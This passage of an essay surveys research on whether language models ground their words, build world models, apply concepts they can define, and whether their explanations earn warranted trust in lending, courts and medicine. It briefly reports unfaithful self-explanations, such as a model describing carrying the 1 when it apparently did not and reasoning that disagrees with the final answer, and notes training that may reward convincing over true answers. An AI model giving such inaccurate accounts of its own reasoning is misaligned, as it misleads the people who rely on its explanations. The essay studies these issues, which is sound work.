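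Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The octopus doesn't know what the signals stand for, so its remarks about coconuts seem to mean something only to the islander who reads them.

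Bender and Koller also thought that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they discuss a version in which the islanders may never notice the switch. The prediction about ability has held up poorly, but the question about meaning remains, because an octopus that never gives itself away still knows coconuts only as signals.

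### How a text-only model could refer to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can refer to coconuts without senses or a body. They distinguish five kinds of grounding. A word can connect to the thing itself, to sensory images, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on, or to a store of facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem, because the other four connect representations to other representations.

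This applies to Harnad's own solution too. Suppose implants recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and did, and a model learned to predict the recordings. Its word for "football" would be richly linked to sights and movements. But the model would still receive only recordings, just as a language model receives only text. The recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does, but something else has to explain why any of it is about footballs.

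For that, Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to mainstream philosophical theories of how brain states come to represent things. They give two conditions:

1. The internal state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned of it from others. Language models learn in a similar way, from text by people who live in the world.
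2. The state exists because it carries that information. Evolution, learning or training must have favoured it for this reason. This condition explains how a state can be wrong, because a state with a job to do can do it badly.

They think fine-tuning meets the second condition most clearly. Developers train chatbots to give accurate answers, so training preserves internal states that help a model get facts right. Word prediction alone may be enough in narrow areas such as board games. They do not claim that models understand language or have minds.

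They also reject the easier argument that a model's internal states are about the world because their structure sometimes mirrors part of it. For instance, given examples of some colours, GPT-3 could work out the red, green and blue values of others that weren't in the prompt. But almost any two sets of things can be mapped onto each other somehow, so a match in structure isn't enough to make one set about the other.

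In a 2026 post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised the argument and drew two critical comments. Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. His objection does not refute them, because they claim only that models refer to things. Wojciech Kryszak's objection is harder to answer. People tune the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller, such as a thermostat, because those states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for grounding, a thermostat's states are grounded too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, but then grounding is a modest achievement, and finding it in a language model would be little evidence of understanding.

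Fine-tuning may also select for tracking what raters find convincing rather than what is true, because raters reward answers they believe are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state may have the function of tracking facts and still often fail at it. The disagreement is then about which function training gave the state. Their case is stronger when training checks answers against something other than opinion, for instance by running code the model wrote.

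Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

The two conditions are easier to meet for some newer robots. Companies train the models that control them on images, language and movements together, so training favours internal states that help the robot's actions succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's internal states represent real features of the world that do not match any human concept. An explanation in ordinary words would then be approximate at best.

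### What models learned from moves and orbits

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes a language model that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or told that there was a board. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they edited that activity to represent a different board position, the predicted moves changed to match it.

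The follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the board was easier to read from the model when researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This is a small example of a model categorising things differently from the people who study it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

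These results are good evidence that word prediction can produce an internal model of whatever generated the words. But a model may contain this information without relying on it for anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict sequences, such as Othello moves.
2. Train it a little more on a new task with made-up answers that depend only on the state of the board.
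3. Check whether it treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same board, and differently when they lead to different boards.

Each part of the third step has a score, where 1 is perfect. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 on treating identical boards alike. A transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71, so the training had not improved the score. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had often learned little more about the board than they needed to predict the next move.

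#### A model that predicted orbits without gravity

The best-known experiment by Vafa and colleagues concerns planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. It did this almost perfectly, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity:

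F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *F* is the force between the sun and a planet, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on examples of the true forces, but it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They then searched for formulas that fitted its predictions on five sets of simulated solar systems and found a different law for each. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance has no effect. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the failure.

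*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), traces the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this well. Without knowing accurately how the bins were arranged, it could not work out distances, let alone forces.

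Liu and colleagues gave their model the coordinates directly and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how much of the orbit's history the model received. The model fitted ellipses to the orbits when given a long history, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, but developed internal representations of forces when given a short one.

This type of network can therefore learn forces from orbits. The researchers supplied some of the physics by limiting the history to the two most recent positions, which are all that Newton's law needs, but that is a much weaker hint than the law itself. The comparison also shows that a correct prediction reveals little about how a model made it. One model extends a curve and the other calculates a force, yet both can predict where the planet will be next, so a faithful explanation would have to be different for each.

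Unlike a model trained only on coordinates, chatbots are trained on text that includes physics books, so they can state Newton's law and solve problems with it.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Teachers often test whether a student understands an idea by asking for a definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let *F*ₕ be all the interpretations that a person might have. A set of questions *S* is a good test for people if

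*f* = *f*\* on every question in *S* implies *f* = *f*\* everywhere, for all *f* in *F*ₕ

A language model may have an interpretation outside *F*ₕ, and could then pass the test but still misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Russian legend. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed such a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it did not.

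"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55, but on that scale 1 means guessing, which is wrong half the time, so the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time.

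Mancoridis and colleagues did not run the same tests on people, although they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Students also recite definitions that they can't apply, so asking for a definition may be a poor test of people's understanding too. To address this, the researchers added questions about examples to the test, but passing the longer test was only a slightly better sign that a model would get further examples right.

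The models are also old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. Even within the study, GPT-4o often contradicted itself about whether its own examples were correct (0.64 on a scale where 1 is guessing), while the newer o3-mini rarely did (0.03). The warning about testing still applies, and it matters for explanations. A model might explain perfectly what "high debt for her income" means and then misread the applicant's payslip, so a good explanation of a rule is not evidence that the model applied it.

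### Easy questions and consistent answers

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note that AI has reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest and contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Yet the same kinds of models still sometimes fail at questions that most people find easy. One question in the test is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

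The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group are close variants of one another. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them chosen at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The score for a group multiplies the results for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in 24 attempts on a group therefore scores one third for it.

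| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on four attempts at all four variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues are only partly right that top models can answer such questions but do not do so reliably. Across the models, about half of the lost marks came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's few failures were nearly all of this kind, so it was consistent even when wrong.

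The test also doesn't show that models are worse than people at easy questions. People who tried the final questions once, without tools, were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models. The researchers didn't test people over sixteen attempts. They also chose questions that at least one model had failed, so models should make fewer errors on everyday questions.

People did best on questions about pictures and worst on those about mathematics, logic and language, while models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on all sixteen attempts fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. Since the models' errors are so unlike people's, they probably reach their right answers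 differently too.

Some of the errors look like a direct result of learning from human text. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and so missed the detail the researchers had changed. There were also 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step but gave a different final answer, so someone who read only the reasoning would have expected a correct answer.

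Two other tests from November 2026 found problems with models' vision. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can combine local details into a whole. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 67%, while GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5V-Turbo scored between 18% and 30%. Two people are a very small comparison group. In the wider study, the best model beat people on one type of item, by 88% to 71%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

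None of this settles whether the models' words are grounded, because someone with poor eyesight may miscount the mugs and still know what a mug is.

### How the three questions come apart

Competence, grounding and faithfulness can occur in almost any combination:

| Case | Competent? | Grounded? | Faithful explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | Yes, at controlling temperature | Yes, if Kryszak is right about what the two conditions imply | Gives none |
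| Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 | Yes | Disputed | Apparently not, since it described carrying the 1 |
| A loan officer who wrongly thinks that part-time workers never repay, and says so | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model that proves a theorem | Yes | Disputed | Unknown without further tests |

The loan officer's honesty does not make the decisions any better. Doubts about grounding are no reason to doubt the theorem, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof, however the model found it. If the model also explains how it got the idea, that account is a self-explanation like any other, and the proof does not confirm it.

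*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model may be reasoning even if it works differently from a person, and compares what models do to the fast, intuitive thinking that people often use. If so, this difference is a poor reason to reject a model's conclusions, but a much better reason not to assume that the model reached them on the same grounds a person would have.

An explanation can also be faithful when it is unclear whether the model's words are grounded. Suppose the bank's model writes that it refused the applicant because of high debt, and the bank confirms this by running the model again without the debt. The applicant and the bank both know what debt is, so she can use the explanation even if Searle is right and the model understands none of it.

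## Whether explanations earn trust, and whether trust needs them

The applicant can use a true explanation of her refusal, but she may also mistake it for evidence that the refusal was right. A bank can explain a bad decision clearly and faithfully, and a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Their trust is warranted only if they rely on the system about as much as its reliability justifies.

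Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire, which is a rough guide to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a fact-checking experiment in which people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

To measure warranted trust, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong, so they can compare how often people accept right and wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Where the data allow, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, because someone who already agreed did not need to rely on it.

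Measuring accuracy alone is not enough. Let *p* be the share of the AI's advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that people accept, and *b* the share of wrong advice that they accept. On yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one,

accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose people accept 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and explanations raise these figures to 90% and 60%. The gap between *a* and *b* is still 30 points, so people are no better at telling good advice from bad. They have only become more willing to accept all of it. The effect on their accuracy depends on how good the AI is:

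| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 62% | 50% |

An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make an explanation look informative when it is merely persuasive.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* classes accepting every output of an accurate system as compliance rather than appropriate reliance. That seems too strict. If a system is right 95% of the time and its user can't tell which 5% is wrong, accepting every output is the best she can do. But somebody has to establish first that the system is right 95% of the time, and an explanation of one output can't do that.

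### An imagined court ruling

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, summarises an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

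Explanations raised cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Affective trust, which is more emotional, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. These changes are sizeable, but people who got an explanation ended up only slightly above the middle of the scale on cognitive trust, and on average they still leaned towards appealing.

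The release does not mention whether the researchers used both correct and incorrect rulings. If they did not, the study cannot show that the added trust was warranted, because an explanation that made people accept unsound rulings as readily as sound ones would produce the same results.

The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to respect. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. If so, a court might gain much of the same trust from a courteous but false explanation, since readers could rarely check it.

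Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. A hearing and a more interpretable decision both narrowed the gap. Courts have good reason to care, because people are more willing to accept losing when they see the procedure as fair. Many philosophers also think that fair treatment matters whatever the outcome, though a procedure can seem fair without being fair.

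The OECD wants explanations partly so that people can challenge harmful outputs, but in the Dublin study explanations made people less inclined to challenge one. That finding is compatible with the OECD's aim if explanations mainly discourage hopeless appeals. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 10 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60 people appeal, including 8 of the 10 who were wrongly ruled against. With explanations, only 45 appeal. Explanations have helped expose mistakes if those 45 include all 10, but have left three more mistakes unchallenged if they include only 5.

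Researchers could test which happens by giving some participants a ruling whose explanation reveals a mistake, such as a debt the person has already paid, and checking whether more of them appeal. Until somebody does, a court that wants fewer appeals has a reason to like explanations whether or not they help anyone find mistakes.

There is even less evidence from real cases. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research, found no study of how AI affected people whose cases it had helped to handle in UK justice settings. People who have lost a real case have more at stake than people who imagine losing one, and they often have a lawyer to read the explanation for them. Results about courts would not necessarily apply to banks either. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) conclude that trust in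 AI is not one thing and varies with the system, the person and the context.

### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in the studies they compared, the AI did better alone than with a person. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the AI does better alone, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their accuracy, as in the top row of the table above.

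Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlights on the words that LIME scored as most important. For the LSAT questions, it was a short written argument.

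For beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. On beer reviews and the LSAT, these explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, they raised accuracy even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

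Larger comparisons found much the same. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, measuring the gap between average scores in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

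Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people classified bird photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for explanations meant for the public, because the people who most need help with a decision may be the least able to tell when the help is wrong.

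Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers that AI agents found and read. This time, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). This may not reverse the earlier result, because the two analyses address somewhat different questions. The new association concerns the gain over people working alone, which explanations could produce by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are. People with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the finding as exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

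Explanations can raise confidence without conveying anything useful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. They varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. People were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

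The extra length did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the same score as in the heart attack study. Guessing gets 0.5, and people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75, so the models contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong that was missing from their usual explanations.

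When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right. This suggests that a short "I am not sure" can be more useful than a paragraph of reasons. People's own answers did not become more accurate, though, probably because few of them knew enough to improve on the model's. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old by now, so the gaps between people's estimates and the models' actual accuracy may have changed in size.

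The same pattern appears when people try to predict what a model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a study of 28 people in which explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The fraud analysts who reviewed cases with different versions of Shapley values also became more confident but not clearly more accurate.

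People may become overconfident even without an explanation. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly stopped people from admitting they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident in them. Paying people for accuracy reduced the effect but did not remove it.

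More detail about how a system reached its advice can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a photo with a list of specifications. Some participants saw a separate assessment from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Even so, people followed the advice more when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement didn't make them more cautious. Written explanations made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy also improved, but following the advice more often is enough to explain that when the AI is usually right.

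Agreement between two sources is often a good sign in everyday life, so it was reasonable for the participants to treat it as one. They could not have known that the researchers had made it uninformative.

### Explanations that help people catch mistakes

Some explanations reduce over-reliance. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only its answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes and accepted 62.5% of its right answers. People who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5% and accepted 89.2%, so here the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's 60%.

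Each group had only 20 people, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting mistakes, and one of the two is probably a copying error. But the differences in accuracy are large, and the same explanations improved both kinds of response.

Studies of visual puzzles did not find this. In one, with 27 participants, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation, although their confidence rose. In a larger one, people who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option, but the difference was not statistically significant.

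This is probably because readers can check a verbal argument against an LSAT question line by line, but find it harder to compare a description in words with a pattern of shapes. But the visual studies also used weaker AI models, so the task may not be the only cause.

Being able to check explanations also seems to matter in fact-checking. In the experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people used the underlying evidence to spot misleading explanations. People who used the evidence more also tended to report relying on the system less.

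When people cannot check an answer, it may help to show them the case against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people:

| What people saw with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
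|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Full reasoning did as well as arguments for and against at widening the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' figures therefore don't support their conclusion that only the arguments improved people's ability to tell the two apart. The full reasoning led people to accept more right answers, while they accepted wrong ones about as often as before. Arguments on both sides seem preferable where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, as in medicine. However, each group made only about 200 judgments, so the differences in the last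 column could all be due to chance.

The study also gives a reason not to evaluate explanations by how helpful users say they are. When people rated the model's reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, 66.7% of their judgments were correct. A company that revises its explanations to get higher ratings might make its customers worse at noticing mistakes.

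Making people warier does not fully solve the problem either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites studies in which interventions such as making people think harder before accepting advice reduced over-reliance but did not make their reliance more appropriate. If people become warier of all advice, they accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice.

These results suggest that an explanation will help the loan applicant most when it is about something she can check. She can compare "high debt" with her own bank statements, but she has no similar way to check whether people with high debt and a low income are less likely to repay.

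### The case that people need reasons

The experiments show that explanations often fail to produce warranted trust, but trust might still require them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gave one of the best-known arguments for explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). It rests on what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests to the institutions that make decisions about you.

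People need this ability both before and after a decision. If a loan applicant knows that the bank takes off an extra 20 points for low income combined with high debt, she can pay off some debt before she applies. If the bank then refuses her and she knows why, she can find a mistake and hold the bank responsible for it. She can do neither if the bank hides its reasons, so Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations from institutions with this kind of power over them.

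This argument depends on whether people can use the explanations they get, and many of the explanations in these experiments would do little to help people advocate for themselves. The Dublin study neither supports nor undermines the argument, which doesn't depend on whether explanations make people feel more trusting. The argument is also more about what institutions owe people than about what makes a belief reasonable. A person could have good evidence that a bank's model is accurate and still fairly complain that the bank won't tell her how it treats her.

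One objection is that she may not need an explanation of each output. The bank could instead publish its criteria, show her the data it holds and give her a real appeal. That would be enough with the one-line scoring rule, because she could work out the explanation herself. But if the bank used a neural network, she would learn very little about what to change or dispute from published criteria such as "income, debt and employment history".

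Even a good description may not tell the applicant what she wants to know. Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people subject to AI decisions need justifications as well as descriptions. The bank can describe exactly how it deducted the extra 20 points without explaining why doing so is fair. A justification might cite evidence that borrowers with both marks default much more often. The applicant could then dispute the evidence or argue that the bank shouldn't use it.

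### The case for trusting what works

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments it can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They could reasonably trust both drugs because they worked. London adds that medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a plausible theory over careful tests of what happens to patients. A plausible explanation may therefore be worse than none if it makes people less likely to test treatments.

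The comparison with aspirin is good but limited. Aspirin's chemistry doesn't change between hospitals, while an AI system may do worse with a new scanner or a different group of patients. This is a reason for more testing, and London agrees that hospitals should use such systems only for tasks on which they have been validated. An unexplained drug is also easier to accept because doctor and patient usually want the same thing and the patient can decline it. A borrower can't opt out of a bank's refusal, so Vredenburgh's argument is stronger for banks and courts than for painkillers.

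Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed the point about reliability in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from testing, checks that small changes don't upset the results, the system's record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They also point out that explaining one algorithm with another leaves the problem unsolved, because people then need a reason to trust the explanation. This is a strong objection to surrogate models and to a chatbot's account of its own reasons.

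The main difficulty is that a system can be reliable on average but unreliable for a particular group. Suppose 90% of a model's cases come from one group, and it is right about 98% of them but only 68% of the rest. It is right 95% of the time overall, but people outside the larger group have much less reason to trust it. Testing can reveal this only if testers think to compare the right groups. An explanation can sometimes reveal a problem they missed, as when LIME showed that an apparently accurate program was sorting posts about religion by words like "Posting".

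Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. A doctor may have good reason to believe an AI system's diagnosis, but the right treatment still depends on what the patient values. Similarly, a bank could know that its model predicts defaults well and still have to decide whether it should use a feature such as the applicant's age.

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics ask more of AI than of people. A judge's written reasons refer to beliefs, aims and evidence, not to what happened in the judge's brain, and society accepts this. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should generally have to meet a similar standard.

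The reasons people give for their own behaviour can also be unfaithful. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misidentified why they had acted as they did. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked. In other experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation guessed the same reasons that the participants gave.

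Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by drawing on common ideas about what usually causes it. Similarly, explanations from unrelated language models predicted a model's answers almost as well as its own explanations did. But Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people tend to report the true cause correctly when it is noticeable and seems plausible.

The argument from a double standard has several good replies. Chater and Myers, in their article for Warwick Business School, accept that people trust one another without inspecting each other's brains. But they add that people share an evolutionary history and similar experiences, so it is safer to infer something about how a person thinks from the reasons she gives than it is with an AI. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

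A strange prejudice also affects more people in a model than in a loan officer, because the model judges everyone who applies. But a model is much easier to investigate. A bank can run it again with one detail changed, while a loan officer can't forget a case and judge it afresh. It isn't unfair to hold models to a stricter standard when that standard is so easy to apply. The stockings experiment is also as good a reason to check human decisions more carefully as to demand less of AI.

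Zerilli and colleagues' argument is therefore persuasive against demanding a full account of how a network works before trusting it, but less so against requiring the bank to keep a record of its data and test whether the reasons it gives are true.

### Trust through trials and proofs

A Swedish trial shows how people can get good evidence about a system without understanding it. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

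This works because doctors usually find out later whether a reading was right. Further tests show whether a suspicious mammogram was a false alarm, and some of the cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms before the next screening. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the results differ because one group was healthier to begin with.

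A woman in the screening programme can reasonably prefer AI-supported reading on this evidence, even if nobody can explain how the network scores an image. But the trial tested radiologists and AI working together in Sweden, so it doesn't show that the AI would do as well alone or in another country. The software also marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at, and the trial doesn't show how much that contributed. She also can't use the trial to check whether her own result is right.

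A computer-checked proof can justify trust in a single output. The invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades, is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Roughly, an operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around, and the question is whether every such rule keeps the points of some smaller part of the space within that part. As the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper signed by its model Claude that proves the answer is no, by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

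Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. Readers can therefore rely on the proof without trusting the model, as long as they trust the checker and somebody confirms that the formal statement expresses the invariant subspace problem. If one definition were slightly wrong, the checker could accept a correct proof of something else. But the definitions and the statement are usually far easier to inspect than a long proof.

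The model's general reliability doesn't matter here either. The checked proof would be just as good if the model had produced 999 faulty proofs before it. The proof also shows mathematicians why the result is true, though not how the model found it.

### Outputs whose correctness nobody observes

The main practical question is what people can observe after the AI has produced its output:

| Output | What people can observe | What this gives them reason to trust |
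|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Whether every step is valid | This proof |
| A computer program | Whether it passes tests | Its behaviour in situations like those tested |
| A mammogram reading | Later tests and diagnoses | The screening method on average |
| An approved loan | Whether the borrower repays | The bank's approvals as a group |
| A refused loan | Usually nothing, because there is no loan to repay | Very little |
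| A court ruling | Sometimes the view of a higher court | The ruling, to the extent that people trust the higher court |

A bank can check whether its model is too strict overall by lending to a random sample of the people the model refused. Suppose it lends to 200 of 10,000 refused applicants, and 120 of them repay. It can then estimate that about 60% of the 10,000 would have repaid, give or take 7 percentage points. If the bank wants to lend only to people who are at least 85% likely to repay, this result gives it no reason to think the model is too strict overall. The bank also loses money on the 80 loans that default.

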